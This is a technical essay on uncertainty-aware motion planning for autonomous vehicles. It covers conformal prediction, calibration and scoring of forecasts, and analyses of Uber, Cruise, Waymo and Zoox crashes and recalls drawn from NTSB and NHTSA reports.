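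To prove this, we rank the new error together with the 99 old ones, making 100 in total. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls outside the circle only if it is among the five largest, which has a 5% chance.

With k past errors and an allowed failure rate δ, the radius is the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Chang and Ahmed had 150 clearance errors and a target of 90%, so they took the 136th smallest. If the required rank is larger than k, the data can't support the guarantee and the set becomes infinite. A 99.9% bound therefore needs at least 999 past errors.

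The argument does not require a good forecaster, though a poor one gets a larger circle. The errors need not follow a bell curve, and the forecaster's own probabilities can be badly calibrated.

The argument does require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but successive errors from a single drive generally are not, because a forecaster that is wrong about a pedestrian now will probably still be wrong a tenth of a second later. The gap between Chang and Ahmed's corrections for Pittsburgh and Singapore suggests that errors from different cities may not be exchangeable either.

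### Conformal planning in simulation

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues built these sets into a planner that replans at every step. They treated each recorded trajectory as a single draw, which avoids the problem of successive errors. To get a guarantee for the whole trip, they divided the permitted failure rate equally among the time steps. With 5% spread over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, the radius at each step is the fifth-largest error.

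In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%) stayed inside their sets at every step, well above the guaranteed 95%. The excess comes from adding up the failure rates as if each step could fail separately, which also makes chance constraints overly cautious. Replanning helped to offset the large sets. It reduced the quantity the planner minimizes to an average of 367, compared with 414 when the robot followed its first plan to the end.

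The team also drove a simulated car through an intersection with four pedestrians. It broke its safety distance in one run out of 100, when the theorem would have allowed five. This is weaker support than it looks, because two practical changes meant the theorem no longer applied to the planner. For each forecast length, the team used the smallest radius they had calculated at any time in the trip. They also let the planner break the distance limit, with a penalty, when it could find no other plan.

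Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, dropped the need for exchangeable data. Their planner adjusts the set as it goes. It keeps a working failure rate δₜ and updates it after each observation by

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where δ is the target and eₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, each success raises the working rate by 0.05 percentage points, which shrinks the set slightly. Each miss lowers it by 0.95 points, undoing 19 successes.

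This method guarantees only average coverage over time, and only for forecasts one step ahead. If the working rate starts at 5%, coverage could fall short of the target by up to 6 percentage points over 100 steps and by up to 0.6 points over 1,000. Misses can also cluster, because the set grows only after the forecast has started to fail, and a car's emergency may last no longer than those first few misses.

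Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each of two target failure rates. When the planner found a plan, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% and 100% of runs. It also passed closer to the frisbee than with two other methods, which suggests the sets were less wasteful. But the planner found a workable plan in only 84% and 81% of runs, compared with 97% and 98% for a method that assumed bell-curve errors. The sets sometimes grew so suddenly that no plan could satisfy them. A drone or car using this method would need a fallback for those cases, and the coverage guarantee does not apply to it.

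### When other road users react

Exchangeability can also fail because of the planner. Engineers collect prediction errors while the car drives in one way, then use them to calculate a safety margin. With that margin, the car keeps further away from people and slows down earlier. People respond differently to it, so the old errors no longer describe the new situation. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that the car's actions do not affect pedestrians, which they thought was approximately true of a cautious car.

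In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) measured what happens when that assumption fails, using simulated vehicles that reacted to one another as they crossed a shared space. When three vehicles all used conformal margins, a single calibration led to forecasts that missed 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. When only one of two vehicles used a margin, forecasts missed just 0.3% of the time, against a target of 15%, and that vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes deadlocked.

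Recalibrating in rounds worked better. After four rounds in which Binny and Dixit also retrained the forecaster, misses with three vehicles fell to 7.1%, and the success rate rose from 88.5% to 97%. Recalibrating without retraining cut misses to 11% but did not improve the success rate. The margins started to change again when the team ran extra rounds.

Even the badly miscalibrated margin kept enough extra distance to prevent most crashes. It missed 40% of outcomes, so the formal guarantee failed, but the three-vehicle simulations ended in a collision 2.3% of the time with it and 35% of the time without any margin.

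*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner meant to keep the guarantee valid in every round. The planner starts with a very large radius, runs, and measures the new errors. Before changing its behaviour, it adds an allowance for how much the change could affect other people. In one test, a drone started with a radius of 8 metres, although the first measured errors required only 1.31. With an assumed sensitivity of 0.6, the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five rounds it was about 1 metre.

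In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, calibrating once made coverage fall from the target of 90% to almost zero, while the cautious updates kept it at the target. The test was designed to expose the problem, since the pedestrian moved away from the car and the forecaster was built to ignore this. In the drone test, every method, including those without a valid guarantee, avoided all collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they changed their behaviour very little.

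Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the sensitivity from limits on how strongly others react to the car, or estimate it from data. So a method that began by avoiding assumptions about other people's behaviour ends up needing one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) has a similar difficulty with its sets for environments that differ from the training data. Such a guarantee requires some limit on how different the new environment can be, which can't be determined from the old data alone.

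Recent methods also differ in their guarantees. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that recalibrating in rounds leads to a stable distribution under suitable conditions but does not guarantee coverage after each round, while online adaptation controls only the long-run average coverage. Its own method, like that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, uses bounds on sensitivity. Researchers have also applied conformal prediction to language-model planners.

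### Average coverage and the rare scene

Even when exchangeability holds, a 95% guarantee is an average over all scenes, so a set can satisfy it while failing in every unusual scene. Suppose 2% of scenes are unusual, and the set never contains the true future in them. If it contains the true future in 97% of ordinary scenes, its overall coverage is 0.98 × 97%, or just over 95%.

The driveway is a case of this kind. Suppose the forecaster always predicts that the other car will stay put, and 1% of cars pull out. Among 99 past driveways, typically about one error will be large and the rest will be a few centimetres. The 95th smallest error will almost certainly be small, because it would be large only if at least five of the 99 cars had pulled out, which has a probability of about one in 300. The set therefore excludes the future in which the other car pulls out, and a planner that relies on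 it will keep its speed. Keeping speed has an expected cost of 10, compared with about 2.1 for easing off.

A stricter target would help, but it requires more data. Easing off is better once p exceeds 0.2%, so the set would have to cover about 99.8% of cases, which requires data from at least 499 comparable driveways. Like a chance constraint, a conformal target doesn't account for how bad a failure would be.

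Binny and Dixit note that the standard 95% guarantee averages over the choice of past data as well as over the next case. A company usually calibrates once and then uses the same radius many times. If it sets the radius from 99 past errors, about one calibration set in 20 will give a radius that later outcomes exceed more than 9% of the time, even if every assumption is true. A larger calibration set makes such a high rate less likely.

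Defenders of conformal methods can answer that no method can learn about a kind of scene missing from its data, and that the condition conformal methods rely on is at least explicit. Engineers can also calibrate separately for driveways, junctions and crossings, which is sensible when they know the relevant categories in advance. But each category needs its own set of past errors, and the dangerous categories tend to have the least data.

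### The price of leaving out probability

A set that includes every unlikely danger has the opposite problem. Suppose p is 0.0001, so that one car in 10,000 pulls out. If "pulls out" is in the set, the planner must ease off at every driveway. Easing off has an expected loss of about 2, compared with 0.1 for keeping speed. The planner would still ease off if the probability were one in a billion.

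Defenders could reply, as in the dispute over CVaR, that the table sets the cost of a crash too low. If that cost were above about 20,000, easing off would be worthwhile even at this probability. But a planner that minimises expected cost can use the higher figure too, and it would still treat a probability of one in 10,000 differently from one in a billion.

A better reply is that nobody knows the probability p of a rare event that precisely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a test with 1/p independent trials has a substantial chance of missing such an event. If the chance of a car pulling out of each driveway is 0.0001, the chance of seeing none pull out in 10,000 driveways is about 37%. They apply the argument to road deaths. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing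 this by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

This is a serious objection to relying on very small forecast probabilities. Engineers can measure how hard cars can brake far more easily than they can verify that only one driver in 10,000 will pull out. But the argument is weaker for constants that describe choices instead of physical limits. RSS assumes that a driver without priority will wait, and how often drivers break that assumption is just as hard to establish as p.

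Many designs combine the two approaches. Zheng and colleagues recommend a filter with formal guarantees around a planner that prepares for several futures. At the driveway, RSS could set the outer limit, and the planner could weigh probability and consequences within it. The car would then ease off when p is 5% and keep its speed when p is 0.0001, without following too closely or pulling into a gap that is too small. The car's behavior within the limit would still depend on the forecast, so if the forecaster badly understated p, the planner could keep the car's speed and the filter would not stop it.

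## Crashes and recalls after a confident wrong forecast

A planner that weighs possible futures by their probability needs those probabilities to be reliable. Public documents on five failures between 2018 and 2025 show what can happen on the road when they aren't. The most detailed document comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates crashes. The other four are recall reports, in which a manufacturer describes a defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update.

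These documents can't show how often forecasts are overconfident, because nobody files a report when a confident forecast turns out right. Companies also write their own recall reports, usually in a few pages, and none of these four gives a probability. The documents are more useful for finding where the software stopped accounting for uncertainty. Only Zoox explicitly blamed misplaced confidence.

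### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at about 70 km/h struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classified her as | Predicted movement |
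|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

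The software predicted each object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified her as one.

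So the forecast was most definite when the software had the least information. The repeated changes in her classification were a sign of doubt, but each new label erased the evidence of her movement. If the software had kept her past positions and she had walked at a steady pace, even a constant-velocity forecast would have shown seconds earlier that she would be in the car's path.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited jerk, the rate at which the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a stop from 20 m/s takes about 42 metres, a distance the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The car could therefore have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before impact. At that point, the software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle and predicted that it would continue along the next lane. A second later, it classified her as a stationary object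 and planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds before impact she had walked into that path too.

The software had now detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the human operator to take over, although the car gave no alert when the suppression began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent the crash. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow gradually. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

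Suppressing the brakes allowed the system to wait for better evidence, but the car did not slow down in the meantime. The forecast came so late that the car was only about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Braking at once under the same jerk limit would have cut the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. The limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted would have cut it to about 37 km/h.

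The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, not the forecast. Her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down, including from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully 2 seconds before impact. The NTSB also listed contributing factors. These included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

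The missing crossing goal was also partly a management failure. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators occasionally met people crossing mid-block and were trained for it. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three.

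Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that kept an object's past positions when its class changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and left Volvo's system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is good evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash, which Uber had studied closely, but weaker evidence about their side effects. Uber saw no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

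### A bus that hid its own front half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

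The two sections of an articulated bus can't travel at different speeds for long. The software used this fact to infer the rear section's motion from the front's, but it should also have inferred the front's motion from the rear's. The visible rear was slowing, which was strong evidence that the front was slowing too.

A tracker can avoid this mistake by increasing its uncertainty about anything it can no longer detect. Suppose it last measured the front moving at 6 m/s and now measures the rear at 3 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s. Trackers commonly combine two estimates by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the old estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the combined speed is 5.4 m/s. If that standard deviation has grown to 2 m/s, the combined speed is 3.1 m/s. Cruise does not explain how its software combined the two, so this is only one possible form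 of the fault.

Cruise had introduced the fault in a release on 12 January, and 300 vehicles were running the affected software at the time of the crash. It updated all of them within two days. Its report doesn't include speeds, distances or a description of what the update changed.

### Two cars and the same towed truck

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared turn lane. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

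Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the defect to incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and calls such encounters exceptionally rare. They may well be, but errors in a fleet are not independent. If they were, and each car had a 1% chance of misjudging some strange vehicle, two cars would both misjudge it one time in 10,000. Cars with the same software share its flaws, so once the first car had misjudged the pickup, the second was likely to do so too. Shared errors don't raise the average number of crashes, but they make crashes come in clusters, and they make an identical copy nearly useless for checking a prediction.

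Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. Waymo does not say what movement the software expected, how confident it was or whether either car braked. The forecast may have left out the uncertainty, or the planner may have failed to use it.

### A car in a driveway in Las Vegas

An unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. This is close to the driveway example, but here the forecaster overestimated the danger. At speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h), the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into its lane, plan a path based on that prediction, and be unable to avoid a collision.

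Overstating the danger is nearly harmless in the driveway example because the self-driving car can only keep its speed or slow down. Suppose it could also swerve to pass behind the other car, with a loss of 0 if that car pulls out and 1000 if it stops in the way. If p is the probability that the other car pulls out, the expected loss is 1000(1 − p) for swerving and 2 + 8p for easing off, so swerving is better only when p exceeds 99.0%. A forecast of 99.9% makes swerving look better, with an expected loss of 1 against 9.99 for easing off. If the true probability is 70%, the expected loss is 300 for swerving and 7.6 for easing off.

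A manoeuvre that relied on the other car continuing to move, such as a swerve, would explain how a false alarm led to a crash, but Zoox does not say that its robotaxi swerved.

Since the fault appeared only above 40 mph (64 km/h), the car seems to have run out of room to correct its mistake. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 20 metres to stop from 64 km/h but only about 8 metres from 40 km/h. Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, once simulation had confirmed the speed threshold, it resumed them in areas with lower maximum speeds. It recalled 270 vehicles and had updated all of them by 17 April.

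A single failure can't prove overconfidence, because one in every hundred forecasts made with 99% confidence should be wrong. Zoox presumably had better grounds for its diagnosis, since it had analysed and simulated the fault, but it didn't publish the stated probability or how often similar forecasts had failed. It also didn't explain the update, which may have corrected the forecast or made the planner rely on it less.

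### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that shows its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a change in one part of the software that affected another part.

Waymo's software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car out of the way. The rule had not caused this problem before the release.

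The problem occurred when the car turned a forecast about intentions into a yes-or-no finding. That finding triggered a rule to get out of the way, which outranked the rule to remain stopped for a school bus. Waymo does not say that the new predictions were less accurate, and they may have been better on average. Testing the forecaster alone against recordings might never have revealed the problem. Waymo says it changed the ranking so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over remaining stopped.

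Waymo identified the behaviour in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Media reports had prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 24 November, agency official Tanya Topka asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. She also asked whether Waymo had a fix and whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

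The problem continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the assistant, in Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. In this case the software had treated its prediction as uncertain and requested help, and the wrong answer came from a person.

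On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It kept the total confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also examine what caused the later incidents. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

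The fix may have had an effect even though most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period since then is much longer. Without incident counts and mileage for both periods, nobody outside Waymo can compare the rates. But the later incidents mean that the fault in Waymo's recall report either survived the update or was not the only cause.

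### Would another kind of planner have helped?

The table gives a judgement for each case, based on what the documents reveal.

| Case | Single forecast and replanning | Probability and cost | Contingency plan | Bounded set of futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes, if it kept her past positions | Only if "crosses" had a probability | Only with a branch for "crosses" | Yes, if unknown objects could move |
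| Cruise bus | Probably, using the rear section's speed | Only if "slows" had enough weight | Probably, with a branch for "slows" | Probably |
| Towed truck | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Perhaps |
| Zoox | Not above 40 mph | Yes, with a calibrated forecast | Yes, if "stops" was still listed | Probably |
| School buses | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with a fixed rule to stay stopped |

These cases support simple forecasts more than they support replanning. Forecasts based only on the visible motion of the woman in Tempe and the rear of the bus in San Francisco might have prevented both crashes. Replanning helps only if new observations improve the forecast. In Tempe, the system discarded earlier evidence when new observations arrived, and in San Francisco, the system gave new observations less weight than its expectation about something it could not see.

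Weighing probability and harm would have helped most in Las Vegas, where even a 2% chance that the other car would stop should have ruled out a plan that depended on it moving. The same method would not have helped in Tempe. Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object, but it did not include walking across the road for anything it had failed to class as a pedestrian. The planner would have multiplied the harm of hitting someone on that path by a probability of zero, so the result would have been zero however severe the harm. A contingency plan would have left out the same path.

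The Cruise bus crash looks like the strongest case for bounded sets, because a safe following distance depends only weakly on the speed of the vehicle ahead. This example uses the RSS formula with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² during that time, and braking at 4 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the bus. A car travelling at 10 m/s then needs a gap of 19.7 metres if the bus is moving at 6 m/s, and 21.3 metres if the bus is moving at 3 m/s. Mistaking 3 m/s for 6 m/s would ruin the forecast but shorten the gap by less than 2 metres. However, the bus had just pulled into the lane, and Cruise does not say whether there was a safe gap when it did.

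A set of possible motions also depends on a model of how things move. A set built from a pickup's normal steering limits might not include the pickup travelling backwards at an angle. In that case, it would be safer to stay clear of anything that occupies part of the lane, provided the software correctly judged what was in the lane.

The law specifies what a car must do at a school bus, so the car doesn't need to predict what the bus driver wants. It still has to recognise the bus's signals, and the January incident shows that a fixed rule fails if someone gives the car wrong information.

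### Scores that ignore probabilities

Better-calibrated forecasts would have helped in some of these cases, but the usual ways of scoring forecasters do little to encourage them. Most benchmarks for motion prediction use a best-of-K score. The forecaster outputs K trajectories, and the score counts only the one closest to what happened. For trajectories ŷ₁ to ŷ_K and a recorded path y over T time steps, the usual version is

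minimum over k of (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₖ,ₜ − yₜ‖

This formula does not use the stated probabilities. At the driveway, a forecaster that gives "stops" 99.9% and "pulls out" 0.1% scores the same as one that gives the reverse, if their trajectories are identical. The score rewards covering many possibilities, which is useful, but a planner also needs the probability of each one. Some versions use the probabilities to choose which K trajectories to score, so the ranking of the probabilities can affect the score, but their exact values still do not.

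A common repair, Brier-minFDE, takes the closest trajectory's endpoint error and adds a penalty of (1 − s)², where s is the probability the forecaster assigned to that trajectory. When only two futures are possible, a forecaster minimises its average penalty by assigning the true probabilities. But mistakes about rare events barely change the average penalty. If a car pulls out 5% of the time, the average penalty is 0.0475 for a forecaster that assigns this a probability of 5% and 0.0499 for one that assigns it 0.1%. In the driveway example, the same mistake raises the expected loss from the planner's choice from 2.4 to 50.

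With three or more possible futures, a forecaster can even lower its average penalty by misstating the probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. Stating them gives an average penalty of 0.400, while stating 61%, 36% and 3% gives 0.387. A forecaster tuned for this score would learn to understate the probability of the least likely future, which is often the one a careful driver worries about.

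The logarithmic score, −ln s, does not have this flaw. Stating the true probabilities gives the best average score for any number of futures, and in the 5% example, stating 0.1% makes the average score about 74% worse. If a future rated impossible happens, the penalty is infinite. Someone still has to decide which predicted trajectory counts as having happened. In their calibration check, Cui and colleagues counted the closest of three trajectories as having happened, even when all three were wrong.

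Forecasters can also produce near-duplicate trajectories, which *Mode-as-Sequence* identified as a persistent fault in 2026. Suppose a forecaster splits a 6% chance that another vehicle will pull out between two almost identical trajectories, at 3% each. Both figures can pass a calibration check, but a planner that ignores every trajectory below 5% would miss the danger entirely. Calibration therefore has to hold for events that change the car's action, such as a vehicle entering its lane, as well as for individual trajectories.

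### Calibration in unfamiliar scenes

Wang and colleagues concluded in their 2025 review that forecasters tend to be overconfident in novel and interactive scenes and underconfident in familiar ones. An overall calibration check can miss this. Suppose a forecaster states a 0.1% chance of a car pulling out in each of 100,000 scenes. The true chance is 0.1% in 99,800 familiar scenes and 30% in 200 unfamiliar ones. About 160 cars will pull out, or 0.16%, which looks close to the stated figure. Even if an engineer corrected every forecast to 0.16%, the car would still keep its speed in every scene, because easing off is better only above 0.2%. In each unfamiliar scene, keeping speed has an expected loss of 300, compared with 4.4 for easing off.

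Chang and Ahmed's corrections for Singapore and Pittsburgh were very different, which shows that location can matter a great deal. But they measured distances for the trajectories one planner chose, so their results do not directly show how inaccurate stated probabilities become in a new city. Few studies of motion prediction test their probabilities against outcomes, so there is less evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion than its importance warrants.

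Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no forecast, a constant of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a probability of 0.1% becomes about 3.1%. This would make the car slow down in the 200 unfamiliar scenes, but also in the 99,800 where the original figure was right, so a useful correction has to treat the two groups differently.

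Comparing forecasts from several networks and calibrating separately for each category of scene can both help with that, but neither would reliably have caught the wrong forecast for the towed pickup. Networks with the same training might all have made the same mistake, and in a category such as "vehicle ahead in the next lane", thousands of ordinary cars would have outnumbered the pickup.

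## Crashes and recalls where the cautious action failed

If some forecasts will be wrong in ways that nobody can correct beforehand, a car can act more cautiously by braking, slowing down, steering away, pulling over or asking a person for help. The safety of each action depends on what happens next, so a cautious car still needs a forecast. Between 2022 and 2026, Cruise and Waymo cars had problems with all five of these actions.

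### Braking in the middle of a turn

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes an oncoming vehicle travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that it would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so an emergency layer called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other vehicle then left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

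Stopping was the right action in only one of the two futures. The penalties below are illustrative, with a blow to the rear side scored as half as bad as a front-end crash.

| Action | Other vehicle turns right | Other vehicle goes straight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finish the turn | 1000 | 0 |
| Stop in the junction | 0 | 500 |

With these numbers, stopping is better if the chance of a right turn is above one in three. A car already halfway across the junction has no equivalent of easing off at the driveway, because no action would do little harm both if the right turn happens and if it doesn't.

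Cruise argues that its car chose the option with the least potential for a serious collision. It may be right. If the other vehicle had a 90% chance of turning right, stopping had an expected loss of 50 and finishing the turn had an expected loss of 900, so stopping would have been a good decision with an unlucky result. But Cruise gives no probability, and although the other vehicle's lane suggested a right turn, its speed was a reason to doubt it. Rounding a corner with a radius of 15 metres at 64 km/h takes a sideways acceleration of 21 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to slow to about 44 km/h first.

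Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. With only one event, the rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in five million. It would be more useful to divide by the number of times the reflexive planner braked during a turn. One crash in 10 such stops would make the feature unacceptable, while one in 10,000 might be acceptable given the crashes it prevented.

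After the crash, Cruise disabled these turns and shrank its service area. It gradually brought the turns back after a 6 July software update improved the car's predictions. Cruise determined that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. The police found the other driver most at fault.

### Traffic close behind

In the driveway table, hard braking has a penalty of 20 whatever the other car does. That figure is an average over moments with and without someone close behind.

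Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 7 metres apart, and the driver behind takes a second to react. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at a relative speed of 29 km/h, even if the rear driver then brakes just as hard. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the rear driver can avoid hitting it. If a rear-end crash has a penalty of 300, hard braking at the driveway is better than keeping speed only when the chance that the other car pulls out exceeds 30%, instead of 2%.

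Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers the company's whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles. The software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up close behind. Cruise gives three possible causes: the software could mispredict the follower's path, its sensors could lose precision at such short range, or it could react wrongly to an unrelated risk ahead. Braking is a strange response to the first two, since it brings the follower closer. The third is the kind of false alarm that led Uber to suppress braking in Tempe.

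NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end crashes, all with a safety driver aboard. Cruise says it gave the agency data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but its recall report doesn't include the rates. Cruise had already changed its perception, prediction and planning software before NHTSA asked for the recall in July 2024. The recall closed the investigation.

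### Slowing for flood water

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed.

Slowing down works at the driveway because the car can still stop once it has learned more. Slowing for water helps in the same way only if the car stops at the edge when it is still unsure. Otherwise it drives into the same deep water a little later. If driving in slowly has a loss of 2 when the water is shallow and 900 when it is too deep, and stopping has a loss of 50, then stopping is better once the chance of deep water exceeds about 5%. Reduced speed was a compromise between two sensible actions, like the forecast for the cyclist that averaged two sensible paths.

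The software may have slowed rather than stopped because a stopped car is itself a hazard on faster roads, the only roads where Waymo says the defect occurs. A high enough penalty for stopping would make driving slowly into the water score better. Waymo doesn't say how the software weighed the two risks or how certain its assessment of the water was.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The decision can then be made before a trip begins, when refusing it costs only a fare. But it depends on a judgement about the weather instead of the car's judgement of the water, so it will sometimes keep cars off dry roads and may sometimes fail to keep them off flooded ones.

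### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall concerned cars that drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software either failing to recognise the zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on two days in April. Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

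Waymo doesn't name the other hazards. The mechanism resembles the school-bus fault, where a rule against blocking priority vehicles outranked the rule to stay stopped. A planner that steers away from one danger has to check the new path for hazards too, and it can choose a coned-off lane because the lane is empty. Since the fleet shares its software, it is unsurprising that seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day.

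The remedy improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which is a sensible response to doubt because workers may be on foot nearby. All the affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The November filing lists 11 events over 40 days, compared with 13 over 38 days in the June filing. These counts aren't enough to tell whether the update helped. We would also need the freeway mileage for each period, because Waymo restricted freeway driving during the first and its fleet had grown by the second.

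A day after the three November incidents, a Waymo car met a rolling roadblock. In a rolling roadblock, a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder. The only safe place was behind the police car, although getting clear of a slow, weaving vehicle would usually be prudent.

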